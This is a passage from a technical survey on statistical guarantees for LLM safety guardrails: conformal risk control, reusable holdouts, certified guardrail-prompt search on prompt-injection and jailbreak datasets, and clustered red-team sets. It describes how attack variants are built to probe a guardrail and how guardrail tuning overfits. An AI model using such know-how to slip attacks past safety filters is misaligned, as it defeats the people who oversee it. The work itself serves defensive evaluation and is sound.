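The stability definition also has to average the right quantity. If it only required the population loss to change little, it would accept a blocklist that refuses exactly the calibration prompts and answers everything else. Swapping one entry leaves the blocklist's population missed-attack rate near 100%, but its empirical rate is zero. Kutin and Niyogi use a very similar example, and prove that good high-probability bounds do follow from a condition they call training stability, which requires that replacing a prompt usually has little effect on the loss on that prompt and on the average loss on the remaining ones. The blocklist fails this condition because it answers any prompt that is removed from the set.

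### Leaving one prompt out

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, builds an average guarantee on a condition of this sort. Put the $n$ calibration prompts and the next prompt $Z_{n+1}$ into one pool, and write $D_{-i}$ for the pool without prompt $i$. The developer's procedure $A$ tunes on $n$ prompts. A second procedure, $A^*$, tunes on all $n+1$. Nobody can run $A^*$ in practice, since the next prompt has not arrived, but it serves as a reference in the proof. The procedure $A$ is $\beta$-stable with respect to $A^*$ if

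$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}\ell(A(D_{-i}),Z_i)\Big]\le\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}\ell(A^*(D_{1:n+1}),Z_i)\Big]+\beta.$$

The left side evaluates each prompt at a setting tuned without it, while the right side evaluates every prompt at the single setting tuned on the whole pool. The definition does not take a worst case over prompts or calibration sets, and it limits changes only in the harmful direction.

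Angelopoulos's first theorem assumes that the $n+1$ prompts are exchangeable and that neither the developer's procedure nor the reference procedure depends on their order. If the reference procedure's expected loss on the next prompt is at most $\alpha-\beta$, the developer's is at most $\alpha$.

Each of the $n+1$ prompts is equally likely to have been the last, so the average on the left equals the expected loss of $A(D_{1:n})$ on $Z_{n+1}$, and the average on the right equals the expected loss of $A^*(D_{1:n+1})$ on $Z_{n+1}$. Substituting both into the definition shows that the first expected loss is at most $(\alpha-\beta)+\beta=\alpha$. The proof doesn't depend on the number of available settings, so it covers guardrail prompts as well as thresholds. The difficult part is finding a suitable reference and a small $\beta$.

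### Conformal risk control for missed attacks

For missed attacks there is a procedure with $\beta=0$. Conformal risk control picks the highest threshold $\tau$ that satisfies

$$\frac{\#\{i\le n: s(X_i)<\tau\}+1}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

The added 1 counts the next harmful prompt as a miss before it arrives. The matching reference procedure picks the highest threshold that misses at most a share $\alpha$ of all $n+1$ prompts.

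We can show that conformal risk control is 0-stable by leaving out prompt $i$ and tuning on the other $n$. The resulting threshold misses at most one more prompt on the whole pool than on those $n$, and the added 1 already accounts for that miss. The threshold therefore meets the reference's condition. Since the reference picks the highest threshold that meets its condition, the leave-one-out threshold is no higher, and so at least as strict. A stricter threshold never turns a refused harmful prompt into an answered one, so the loss on prompt $i$ is no larger than under the reference. Averaging over $i$ gives $\beta=0$.

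By construction, the reference threshold misses at most a share $\alpha$ of the pool. Because the prompts are exchangeable, its expected loss on the next prompt is also at most $\alpha$. The theorem then gives the average guarantee for the developer's threshold.

Even with no misses, the condition requires $1/(n+1)\le\alpha$. The smallest usable calibration set therefore has 19 harmful prompts for a target of 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. The high-probability guarantee needed 59, 299 and 2,995 for the same targets.

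### What the guarantee allows with 199 prompts

With $n=199$ and a target of 5%, the number of misses plus one can be at most 10, so the developer may raise the threshold until it misses nine calibration prompts. The threshold is then the tenth-lowest score. If there are no ties, the next harmful prompt gets through with a probability of exactly $10/200=5\%$, by the same ranking argument as for the lowest-score rule.

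This 5% is an average over calibration sets. Suppose the prompts are i.i.d. and the scores have a continuous distribution. Replace each score by the share of all harmful prompts that score below it. These shares are uniform between 0 and 1, and the population missed-attack rate at the chosen threshold is the tenth-smallest of 199 of them. That quantity follows a Beta distribution:

$$R(\hat\tau)\sim\mathrm{Beta}(10,190).$$

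The tuned threshold's true miss rate has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With nine misses allowed, the binomial sum from the previous section gives a 46% chance that the rate exceeds 5%, so nearly half of developers who follow the rule correctly exceed their target. One in twenty gets a rate above about 7.8%.

A larger calibration set makes the overshoot smaller but hardly less frequent. With 1,999 prompts, the rule allows 99 misses and the standard deviation falls to 0.5 points, but about half of draws still exceed 5%. A developer with 199 prompts who wants 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5% can allow only four misses instead of nine. The expected rate is then 2.5%, and the stricter threshold will usually refuse more benign prompts.

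### Losses that also count false refusals

A developer may prefer to limit one combined loss, with a penalty of 1 for answering a harmful prompt and $c$ for refusing a benign one. This loss can rise and fall as the threshold changes. In the toy example with $c=1$, thresholds of 0.82, 0.70, 0.64, 0.45, 0.43 and 0.30 give 3, 4, 3, 4, 3 and 4 errors, respectively, on the 20 prompts.

The proof of 0-stability assumes that a stricter threshold never increases the loss on the prompt left out. This assumption fails if that prompt is benign, because a stricter threshold can only increase its loss. *Learn then Test* still works because it tests each configuration separately, but the average guarantee needs a new argument.

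How far the expected loss can exceed the target depends on how many settings are available. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) analyses an example with $N$ faulty settings, each of which fails on a random share of prompts independently of the others, followed by one setting that never fails. Suppose the share is 10%, the target is 5% and $n=199$. The rule takes the first setting with nine or fewer failures. Each faulty setting has a 0.38% chance of meeting this condition. With 100 faulty settings, the rule picks one of them in 31% of draws, and the expected loss is 3.1%. With 1,000, it does so in 98% of draws, and the expected loss is 9.8%, nearly twice the target. Adjacent thresholds make almost the same errors, so there are far fewer independent chances for a faulty threshold to pass by luck. A long list of guardrail prompts with unrelated weaknesses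 is closer to the example.

Angelopoulos offers several replacements for the missing step, each with its own price. The most general covers any loss between 0 and 1 on a finite grid of $N$ settings, with i.i.d. prompts and no inflation of the calibration loss. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, the chance that some setting looks acceptable although its population loss exceeds $\alpha+\varepsilon$ is at most $Ne^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. In that event the loss is at most 1, so

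$$\mathbb{E}[R(\hat\theta)]\le\alpha+\varepsilon+Ne^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

for every $\varepsilon\ge0$, where $\hat\theta$ is the chosen setting. The best $\varepsilon$ makes the excess over $\alpha$ of order $1/\sqrt n$, apart from logarithms. For 101 settings it is 7.5 points with 1,000 prompts and 2.5 points with 10,000. The result also assumes a setting with zero loss on every prompt. Refusing everything plays that role for missed attacks, but under a combined loss it incurs the charge $c$ on every benign prompt.

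Smooth losses allow a much smaller excess. Let $\theta$ be a continuous setting, and suppose that moving it by a distance $t$ changes the loss on any prompt by at most $Lt$. Suppose also that the average loss over the pool crosses $\alpha$ cleanly. Near its first crossing it must fall with a slope of at least $m$, and further to the left it must stay well above $\alpha$. Removing one prompt shifts the average loss by at most $1/(n+1)$ at any setting, so it shifts the crossing by at most $1/(m(n+1))$, and

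$$\mathbb{E}[R(\hat\theta)]\le\alpha+\frac{L}{m(n+1)}.$$

With $L=10$, $m=0.5$ and $n=999$, the excess is 2 percentage points, and it shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The clean crossing matters because if the curve approached $\alpha$ in two distant places, one prompt could move the chosen threshold from one to the other.

The loss for a refusal threshold jumps, so the bound for smooth losses does not cover it directly. Angelopoulos suggests adding randomness. For instance, the system could refuse prompts near the threshold with a probability that rises gradually from 0 to 1. If that rise covers a score range of 0.1, then $L=10$. An attacker who can resubmit a prompt would also benefit from this randomness.

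### A limit on what gets through

The error rate among the cases a model chooses to answer can also rise and fall as the threshold changes. Angelopoulos treats this as selective classification, the same kind of problem as in Kotte's abstaining language models. For refusals, the corresponding target is that at most a share $\alpha$ of the prompts that pass the filter are harmful. Lowering the threshold can raise this share if it removes more benign prompts than harmful ones.

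Angelopoulos rewrites the target as an average loss. A passed prompt costs 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is benign, and a refused prompt costs $\alpha$. The average is at most $\alpha$ exactly when the harmful share of passed prompts is. He then bounds the stability constant by

$$\beta=\frac{2\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}.$$

We can find $K$ by ranking the prompts by score, removing each one in turn, and recording the largest number of places the chosen cut-off moves. A classifier that separates harmful from benign prompts well should give a small $K$, because the harmful share passes quickly through the target as the threshold changes. If the share stays near the target over a long range of scores, removing one prompt can move the cut-off many places.

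With $\alpha=5\%$, $n=999$ and an expected $K$ of 3, $\beta$ is 0.57 points. Angelopoulos's corollary adds $\beta$ to the target error rate, but the rewritten loss averages over all prompts, not just those that pass. If a share $p$ of prompts pass, the bound on the harmful share among them exceeds the target by $\beta/p$. Dividing by $p$ barely matters at $p=90\%$, but at $p=10\%$ the excess is 5.7 points, which more than doubles the bound.

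For configurations with several continuous parameters, Angelopoulos returns to penalised fitting. If the loss is convex and changes by at most $\rho(z)$ per unit of distance in the parameters, then $\beta\le 2\,\mathbb{E}[\rho(Z)^2]/(\lambda(n+1))$. The resulting guarantee compares the fitted parameters with the best possible ones and does not enforce a chosen $\alpha$. The count of missed attacks is not convex, so a developer would have to fit a smooth substitute, and the bound would apply to that substitute.

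### Estimating stability from the calibration set

These formulas contain quantities that a developer rarely knows, such as the slope $m$ or the expected $K$. In his experiments, Angelopoulos estimates $\beta$ with the bootstrap. He draws $n+1$ examples from the calibration set with replacement, then tunes the threshold once on all of them and once with each left out. He records how much the average loss on the left-out examples exceeds the average loss when the threshold is tuned on all $n+1$. The estimate $\hat\beta$ is the mean of this difference over many draws, or zero if the mean is negative. He then runs the procedure with the target $\alpha-\hat\beta$.

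The estimates were small. For an ImageNet classifier that could abstain, with 1,000 calibration images, $\hat\beta$ was 0.006. Accuracy was slightly below the 90% target without the correction and slightly above it with the correction. For recidivism predictions adjusted across racial groups and sexes, the estimate was 0.0018. For two tasks of outlining polyps in medical images, the estimates were 0.00007 and 0.000056, too small to make a practical difference.

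None of these experiments concerns refusals, and a threshold tuned on a few hundred red-team prompts may well be less stable than one tuned to outline polyps. The bootstrap step also lacks a proof, which Angelopoulos leaves to future work. Its estimate may be too low because resampling creates duplicates. When the bootstrap draws $n+1$ examples from $n$ with replacement, about 63% of the draws have at least one identical copy elsewhere in the sample, so leaving one of them out does not really hide it from the procedure. The correction also changes the target, and stability at the new target may differ from stability at the old one.

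### An alternative that does not use stability

Aldirawi and colleagues, writing in April 2026, avoid estimating anything. They treat a non-monotone loss as a choice among $N$ settings and bound the largest gap $\Delta$ between the empirical and population loss of any setting. The chosen setting has an empirical loss of at most $\alpha$, so its population loss is at most $\alpha+\Delta$. For losses between 0 and 1 the expected value of $\Delta$ is at most

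$$\mathcal D(N,n)=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N)}{2n}}+\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2n\ln(2N)}}.$$

A developer who tunes to $\alpha-\mathcal D(N,n)$ instead of $\alpha$ gets the average guarantee at $\alpha$. For 101 settings, the correction is 5.6 points with 1,000 prompts and 1.8 points with 10,000, somewhat less than under Angelopoulos's grid bound. This is still large for a target of 5%. The corrected target is negative below about 1,270 prompts, and reducing the correction to 1 point takes about 32,000. Aldirawi and colleagues also prove that, for some loss distributions, the uncorrected rule exceeds its target by an amount of the same order, $\sqrt{\log N/n}$, though a different selection rule might do better.

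The method needs a fallback in case no setting meets the corrected target. The fallback's population loss must be no greater than that target, which is a weaker requirement than Angelopoulos's zero loss on every prompt. Refusing everything may still exceed the target. For example, if 99% of traffic is benign and each false refusal has a loss of 0.1, the expected loss is 0.099. But the proof doesn't use the order of the settings, so the fallback can be any configuration that earlier, separate data showed to meet the requirement.

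An older remedy makes the loss monotone by replacing the loss on each prompt with its worst value at any stricter setting. This works well for a loss that only occasionally rises as the setting gets stricter. It is useless for a combined refusal loss if the strictest setting refuses everything, because every benign prompt then counts as refused at every threshold.

Aldirawi and colleagues ran an object-detection test with 2,500 calibration images, 200 settings and a target loss of 33%. Over 3,000 random splits, the loss on a test sample exceeded the target in about 48% of splits with plain conformal risk control, 45% with a bootstrap correction, and about 1% with their own method. The 48% is consistent with an average guarantee, as the Beta calculation shows. The bootstrap version differed from Angelopoulos's in using the 90th percentile of the absolute deviations instead of their mean. The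 1% is an empirical result and does not confirm the theorem, because the theorem's condition probably did not hold. The formula gives a corrected target of about 29%, but the fallback had an average loss of about 32%.

### Stable rules can still be bad

A system that answers every prompt, whatever the calibration set contains, has $\gamma=0$ and is also perfectly leave-one-out stable. Its missed-attack rate is 100% on both the calibration set and new prompts. Stability limits the difference between the two rates, not the rates themselves, a distinction that Kutin and Niyogi also draw. In Angelopoulos's theorem, the low rate comes from the reference procedure, which must meet the target before stability can extend that guarantee to the tuned threshold.

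The proofs also depend on exchanging a calibration prompt with the next prompt. If the next prompt comes from another distribution, the exchange is invalid, and even $\gamma=0$ gives no protection. Cognetti and Krishnamachari's Jev filter with its threshold held at 0.50 is a constant rule, so $\gamma=0$, but it missed a far larger share of the unsafe XSTest prompts than of the AdvBench prompts.

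## Tuning repeatedly on the same prompts

Developers usually tune a guardrail prompt over several rounds. In each round they test it on the same red-team set, read the attacks it missed and rewrite it. After a few rounds the wording depends on those particular attacks, and the measured missed-attack rate can fall without any improvement on new ones, which is called adaptive overfitting.

The Clopper–Pearson limit assumes a configuration chosen without looking at the calibration set, and *Learn then Test* assumes a list fixed in advance. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain why such bounds fail here. A test of the fifth version may be reliable for any text fixed beforehand. But the text that the developer actually tests depends on four earlier results from the same prompts, so those prompts are no longer an independent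 sample for judging it, and correcting for the number of versions tested does not solve this problem.

### Useless rules with a good score

Suppose a calibration set has 250 harmful and 250 benign prompts. A developer writes 1,000 rules. Each rule scrambles a prompt's text into a number in its own way and refuses the prompt if the number is even. Every rule is useless, with a missed-attack rate and a false-refusal rate of 50% on new prompts. By luck, about 480 rules classify more than half of the calibration prompts correctly, and their average accuracy on those prompts is about 52%. The developer keeps these rules and lets them vote on each prompt.

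The vote is right on about 79% of the calibration prompts, and on new prompts it is still right half the time. Each kept rule is slightly more likely to be right than wrong on any given calibration prompt, because that prompt helped to decide whether the developer kept the rule. Over 480 votes, these small advantages add up to an average lead of about 18 votes for the right answer, against a random spread of about 22. With $k$ rules and $n$ prompts, the share that the vote gets right is roughly

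$$\Phi\big(\sqrt{k/(\pi n)}\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Even 100 rules give about 60%.

A union bound over the 1,000 rules and the final vote would give a margin of 10 points, but the measured accuracy is 29 points too high. The bound fails because the vote was not fixed before the test. Each rule's result decided whether it stayed in the vote, so there were $2^{1000}$ possible votes, and a bound that covers them all has a margin of 83 points.

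*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes nearly the same attack on the leaderboard of a machine-learning competition. The public scores used 4,000 labels, and the combined submission beat chance on those but not on the other 8,000. Dwork and colleagues produced the same effect with an ordinary analysis rather than an attack. They generated 10,000 training and 10,000 test examples with random labels and 10,000 meaningless attributes, then built a classifier from 500 attributes that correlated with the labels in both sets. It scored over 63% on both sets, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%.

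Ordinary reuse often does much less damage. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites studies in which gains on old benchmarks largely carried over to new test sets, despite years of reuse. It also reports that giving AI agents access to the validation data can steer them into overfitting when they do machine-learning research. In *The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026), an easy labelling task showed no overfitting because every prompt recipe scored perfectly on the reused data and on fresh data. In a stress test with made-up labels, some recipes copied up to eight validation examples into the prompt. Recipes that copied more had inflated validation accuracy and poor accuracy on fresh examples. A developer who pastes missed attacks from the calibration set into the guardrail prompt risks the same overfitting.

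### Limiting what each test reveals

The developer could use a fresh set of prompts in every round. For 20 rounds, a target of 1% and 95% confidence overall, each set needs 597 prompts without a miss, or 11,940 in total.

It takes fewer prompts to keep one set hidden and release only "pass" or "fail" after each test. If the developer's next rewrite depends on the hidden prompts only through these answers, the possible searches form a tree that can be written out in advance, with one configuration in the first round, two in the second, four in the third, and $2^{20}-1$ in total over 20 rounds. A union bound over all of them requires 1,678 prompts without a miss. Dwork and colleagues prove the general version, in which $b$ bits of earlier answers multiply the failure probability of the next test by at most $2^b$.

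A search that nearly always gets the expected answer reveals even less. If it runs for up to 100 rounds but ends at the third "fail", the tree has 166,750 configurations, and 1,495 prompts are enough. Dwork and colleagues call this method SparseValidate. *The Ladder* applies a similar idea to leaderboards by publishing a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best.

Random noise can also limit what an answer reveals. Differential privacy, a condition first developed to protect individuals in published statistics, makes this exact. A randomised procedure $A$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if

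$$\Pr(A(D)\in S)\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr(A(D')\in S)$$

for every set $S$ of possible outputs and every two calibration sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one prompt. This is a form of algorithmic stability. If $A$ picks a configuration, replacing one calibration prompt changes the probability that the system answers a given harmful prompt by at most $e^{\varepsilon}-1$. The exchange argument from the previous section then bounds the expected gap between the population and empirical rates by the same amount, which is 5.1 points for $\varepsilon=0.05$. Unlike with a hard threshold, one prompt can only shift probabilities here.

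Differential privacy also still holds when procedures are used repeatedly. Dwork and colleagues point out that under older stability conditions, a chain of stable procedures, each using the results of the last, may be unstable as a whole. A chain of private procedures remains private, and the values of $\varepsilon$ add up. The developer can then use the private answers in any way without increasing the total $\varepsilon$, as long as they don't look at the prompts again.

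However, adding noise to every answer gives only a weak guarantee when there are many answers. Changing one of $n$ harmful prompts moves the missed-attack rate by at most $1/n$, so adding Laplace noise (a symmetric distribution with exponential tails) with an average size of $\sigma$ makes the answer $1/(\sigma n)$-private. With 5,000 harmful prompts and an average noise of 1 point, each answer adds 0.02 to the total $\varepsilon$. After two answers, the expected gap is at most about 4 points, but after 100 answers, $\varepsilon=2$ and the bound exceeds 100 points. With finer accounting of the privacy loss, the required number of prompts grows with the square root of the number of answers. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) notes that this is nearly optimal for computationally efficient methods that answer arbitrary queries of this kind.

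### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues reduce the cost with an algorithm called Thresholdout, which spends its budget only when the developer has overfitted. The developer has free access to a set of training prompts and can query a hidden holdout set, here the calibration set, only through the algorithm. Someone first chooses a tolerance $T$, a noise level $\sigma$ and a budget $B$. For each new configuration, Thresholdout does the following:

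1. It computes the missed-attack rate on the training prompts and on the hidden prompts.
2. It compares the difference between them with $T$, after adding random noise to the comparison.
3. If the difference is small, it returns the training rate, so the developer learns only that the two rates are close.
4. If the difference is large, it returns the hidden rate plus noise and reduces the budget by one.
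5. Once the budget reaches zero, it returns a stop symbol to every further query.

With a tolerance of 4 points, a developer whose configuration misses 3% of the training attacks and 4% of the hidden ones usually gets the answer 3%. If a rewrite lowers the training miss rate to 2% but the hidden miss rate is 9%, the developer gets an answer near 9% and has one fewer failure left. After the stop symbol, the developer can keep rewriting but needs new prompts to test the results.

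The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as few of them overfit. But the theorem requires about 25 million hidden prompts for 40 queries, with a budget of five failures, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues say that its parameter values are not meant for direct use. They used much less noise in their experiment, and Thresholdout still prevented the false 63% on random labels. When they made 20 attributes informative, the same analysis found a good classifier.

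### Guess-and-Check

In *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019) found that worst-case bounds of this kind often do worse than splitting the data into fresh pieces, because the bounds have to hold even for an analyst who deliberately tries to overfit. Their alternative, Guess-and-Check, accepts an estimate and a margin of error from any source, however unreliable, and checks them on hidden data. In simulations with up to 40,000 queries, it did better than data splitting when there were about 2,000 examples or more. In one run with 30,000 examples, only four of the 40,000 checks failed.

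Jawad and colleagues adapted it to upper limits on the missed-attack rate. The guess is the Clopper–Pearson limit on the training prompts. If the guess is above the target $\alpha$, the configuration fails without using the hidden prompts. Otherwise, the algorithm computes the same limit on the hidden prompts. If the hidden limit is lower than the guess, the check succeeds and the developer receives the guess. If not, the check fails and the developer receives the hidden rate, rounded down to a coarse grid, plus the margin from the training limit.

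Each check uses its own failure probability,

$$\beta=\frac{\delta\,c_i\,c_f}{\nu},\qquad c_j=\frac{6}{\pi^2(j+1)^2},$$

where $i$ is the number of earlier checks and $f$ the number that failed. The weights $c_j$ add up to 1, and $\nu$ counts the possible histories with $i$ checks and $f$ failures, including the rounded values that the developer could have received. The proof uses the same tree as pass-or-fail feedback. Once the training prompts and the random choices of the rewriter are fixed, the history of answers determines the next configuration, and the failure probabilities over the whole tree add up to at most $\delta$. A success enlarges the tree only a little, but a failure multiplies $\nu$ by the number of grid values, which makes later limits wider.

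The margin from the training limit has to cover both the rounding error and the sampling error on the hidden prompts. If it is too small to cover the sampling error alone, no grid is fine enough and the budget has run out. The algorithm then returns the stop symbol and the search ends.

In the largest test by Jawad and colleagues, the training set has 301 attacks and the hidden set 903. With $\delta=10\%$, the first check uses $\beta=3.7\%$. A guardrail prompt that misses 15 training attacks has a training limit of 7.8%. If it also misses 45 hidden attacks, the hidden limit is 6.5%, so the check succeeds and the developer receives 7.8%. If it misses 60 instead, the check fails. The margin from the training limit is then 2.8 points, but sampling error alone requires a margin of 4.7, so the search stops. With a 10% target and sets of this size, any failed check ends the search because the formulas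 leave no valid grid.

### A fixed pool and a search with feedback

Jawad and colleagues studied guardrails in which a general-purpose language model, the judge, reads an input and replies BLOCK or ALLOW. The judge gives no score to set a threshold on, so they tuned its instructions instead.

Their fixed-pool method, CPS (Certified Prompt Search), uses an existing optimiser called GEPA to write 20 guardrail prompts, each from a different random sample of the training data. It tests them on the calibration set only after all 20 are written, using *Learn then Test* with a union bound over the 20. Among the prompts that meet the target, it picks the one that passes the most benign inputs.

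The feedback method, CRISP, starts from one simple guardrail prompt and runs for up to 20 rounds. In each round, a language model can rewrite the best certified prompt to pass more benign inputs, and the most promising uncertified prompt to block more attacks. The rewriter receives a few training examples that the guardrail got wrong and a few that it must keep getting right, but no calibration prompts. Guess-and-Check then tests whether each rewrite can be certified. CRISP leaves the benign calibration prompts unused until it makes the final choice among the certified prompts. With the 897 benign prompts in the largest set, theory guarantees at 90% confidence that the chosen prompt's benign pass rate is within 12 percentage points of the best certified prompt's rate.

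They split each of four datasets at random, with 20% for training, 60% for calibration and 20% for testing:

| Dataset | What the judge reads | Attacks for calibration | Attacks for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | Documents that may hide instructions to an AI system | 903 | 294 |
| Deepset | User messages that may contain direct injections or jailbreaks | 149 | 55 |
| System-prompt leakage | Replies that may reveal confidential instructions | 140 | 52 |
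| Sensitive information | Replies that may disclose personal data | 889 | 306 |

For BIPIA and Deepset, Jawad and colleagues used two judges, gpt-4o-mini and gpt-5.4-mini, and targets of 10%, 20% and 30%, which makes 12 settings. The confidence level was 90%. On the test prompts, the selected guardrails performed as follows:

| Judge and dataset | Target | CPS: attacks missed | CPS: benign inputs passed | CRISP: attacks missed | CRISP: benign inputs passed |
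|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, BIPIA | 10% | 6% | 84% | 2% | 58% |
| | 20% | 12% | 86% | 11% | 86% |
| | 30% | 25% | 88% | 20% | 86% |
| gpt-4o-mini, Deepset | 10% | none certified | – | 2% | 83% |
| | 20% | 5% | 97% | 13% | 95% |
| | 30% | 16% | 96% | 11% | 96% |
| gpt-5.4-mini, BIPIA | 10% | none certified | – | 1% | 78% |
| | 20% | none certified | – | 14% | 85% |
| | 30% | 17% | 86% | 18% | 89% |
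| gpt-5.4-mini, Deepset | 10% | none certified | – | 4% | 94% |
| | 20% | 9% | 99% | 5% | 99% |
| | 30% | 15% | 100% | 9% | 100% |

CPS certified a prompt in 8 of the 12 settings and CRISP in all 12. Every certified prompt stayed within its target on the test split. The same was true on the other two datasets, where Jawad and colleagues used only gpt-5.4-mini and a 30% target. For comparison, the simple starting prompt missed 60% of the BIPIA attacks with gpt-4o-mini, and the prompt GEPA selected on its own missed 33%.

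With gpt-4o-mini on BIPIA, the CRISP guardrail refused 42% of benign inputs at the 10% target, compared with 14% at a 20% target. CPS also met the 10% target there and refused only 16%. CRISP was better at finding a prompt it could certify, but its guardrails were no better than those from CPS. In the eight settings where both methods certified a prompt, CRISP passed more benign inputs in one, fewer in three and the same share in four.

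Small samples explain part of CPS's difficulty. To meet a 10% target on Deepset, a prompt in a pool of 20 can miss at most 5 of the 149 calibration attacks, or 3.4%. On BIPIA the limit is 67 of 903, or 7.4%. The pool was also a handicap, because GEPA optimises average accuracy, which does not favour unusually strict prompts. A fixed pool with a few deliberately strict prompts might have closed much of the gap. CRISP also wrote prompts differently and could test up to 41 of them, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback.

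CRISP's gains came early. In a longer run on BIPIA with gpt-5.4-mini and a 20% target, the starting prompt failed and the first rewrite passed, but only 50% of benign test inputs got through. By round 10 the share had risen to 83%, and 30 more rounds did not change the selected prompt.

### How far the test reaches

One random split can hardly test a guarantee that may fail in 10% of draws. In an appendix, Jawad and colleagues resampled BIPIA 50 times, with 600 attacks and 600 benign inputs each time, and reran CRISP with gpt-4o-mini. At a 20% target, it certified a prompt in 49 of the 50 splits, and all 49 stayed within the target on test inputs. At 30%, it certified a prompt in all 50, and all 50 stayed within the target. The average missed-attack rates were 9% and 15%, about half the allowed rates, so the method is probably stricter than it needs to be and refuses some benign inputs unnecessarily.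 They did not repeat the check for CPS or for the 10% target, and the 50 samples overlap because they come from the same pool.

Another experiment gave an attacker up to 100 tries. Jawad and colleagues took 30 attacks from the BIPIA test split and made many variants of each by changing letters, adding harmless text or moving the injected instruction. They counted an attack as successful if the guardrail allowed any variant. The CRISP guardrail with the 10% target let through at most 2 of the 30 attacks (7%), while GEPA's let through 80%. Much of this difference may come from strictness, because the CRISP guardrail passed only 58% of benign inputs and GEPA's passed 90%. The sample is also small, and the 95% upper confidence limit on 2 in 30 is about 20%. Jawad and colleagues call the experiment a robustness diagnostic and exclude it from the guarantee, which covers a single try. The variants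 were prepared in advance, so the experiment did not test an attacker who adjusts each attempt to the guardrail's replies.

Because the splits are random, the test prompts are exchangeable with the calibration prompts. This is the right way to check whether the Guess-and-Check guarantee holds when a search reuses the same prompts, and the results support it. The results cannot show how a certified guardrail handles attacks from another source. Jawad and colleagues removed exact duplicates before splitting, but close variants of one attack could still appear in both sets. They list small calibration sets, searches that stop early and attackers who adapt as limitations, and warn that a change in "the attack mix, user population, or judge model can invalidate the certificate".

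## Red-team prompts that are clustered or drawn from the wrong mixture

The guarantees in the previous sections assume that the calibration prompts are i.i.d., or at least exchangeable with the next prompt. Many red-team sets violate this assumption even before attackers react to the system. A typical set puts a long list of harmful requests into a few jailbreak templates, and prompts that share a template tend to succeed or fail together. This correlation makes the measured missed-attack rate less precise than it would be with the same number of independent prompts. The mix of templates may also differ from the mix attackers use, which would bias the measured rate, and adding more prompts from the same mix would not remove the bias.

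### A thousand prompts from 20 templates

Suppose a developer puts 50 requests into each of 20 templates and uses the resulting 1,000 prompts to test a threshold fixed in advance. The true missed-attack rate is 5%, and misses on two prompts with the same template have a correlation of $\rho=0.3$. If the system misses one prompt, the chance that it also misses any given other prompt with the same template is 33.5% instead of 5%.

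Each prompt adds its own variance of $R(1-R)$ to the total, plus a covariance of $\rho R(1-R)$ with each of its siblings. With $m$ prompts per template, the variance of the measured rate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R_n)=\frac{R(1-R)}{n}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, attributes to the survey statistician Kish. Here it is $1+49\times0.3=15.7$, so the standard error rises from 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points. The effective sample size, which is the number of independent prompts that would be as informative as these 1,000, is about 64.

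Adding requests to the same templates barely helps. With 20 templates and a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size stays below $20/0.3\approx67$ however many requests the developer writes. Spreading 1,000 prompts over 200 templates would raise it to 455. If the same 50 requests go into each of the 20 templates, prompts that share a request are also correlated. A correlation of 0.1 between them would increase the design effect to 17.6.

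The value of 0.3 is an assumption, but correlations within clusters can be about as high in ordinary benchmarks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, computed standard errors for Anthropic models with and without correcting for clusters. On MGSM, which has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages, the correction made the standard error 1.88 times larger, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the factor was 3.05.

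Miller's correction estimates the correlation from the data by multiplying the deviations from the mean for every pair of siblings and adding up the products. It works poorly with few clusters. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 and reports that, with 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8–12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that intervals based on the normal approximation fail on simulated clustered questions. A bootstrap also has to resample whole clusters, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples questions instead of individual paraphrases. With 20 templates, such a bootstrap still has only 20 units to resample.

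Real attacks do not always fall into separate templates. One jailbreak may combine role-play with Base64, and another may combine role-play with a suffix. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures how many ingredients two jailbreaks share, ignoring those common to every candidate, and collects these similarities in a matrix $\mathbf R$. With a weight $w_v$ for each jailbreak, the effective number is

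$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_v w_v\big)^2}{\mathbf w^\top\mathbf R\,\mathbf w}.$$

With equal weights and a similarity of 0.3 between siblings, this formula also gives 64 for the 1,000 prompts. But shared ingredients are only a proxy for correlated misses, since two jailbreaks that share no ingredients may exploit the same weakness in the classifier.

### What a clean run proves

If the system misses none of the 1,000 prompts, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on its missed-attack rate is 0.3%, assuming the prompts are independent. For prompts clustered by template, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own missed-attack rate and these rates follow a Beta distribution. She warns against putting the effective sample size of 64 into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which would give 4.6%, because the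 design effect describes a variance and the formula needs a whole number of independent trials.

The result depends heavily on how the rates vary between templates:

| Assumption | 95% upper limit after no misses in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| All prompts are independent | 0.3% |
| Template rates follow a Beta distribution, $\rho=0.3$ | 1.9% |
| Most templates never work and a few work on about a third of requests, $\rho=0.3$ | 4.6% |
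| Templates are independent, with any dependence inside them | 13.9% |

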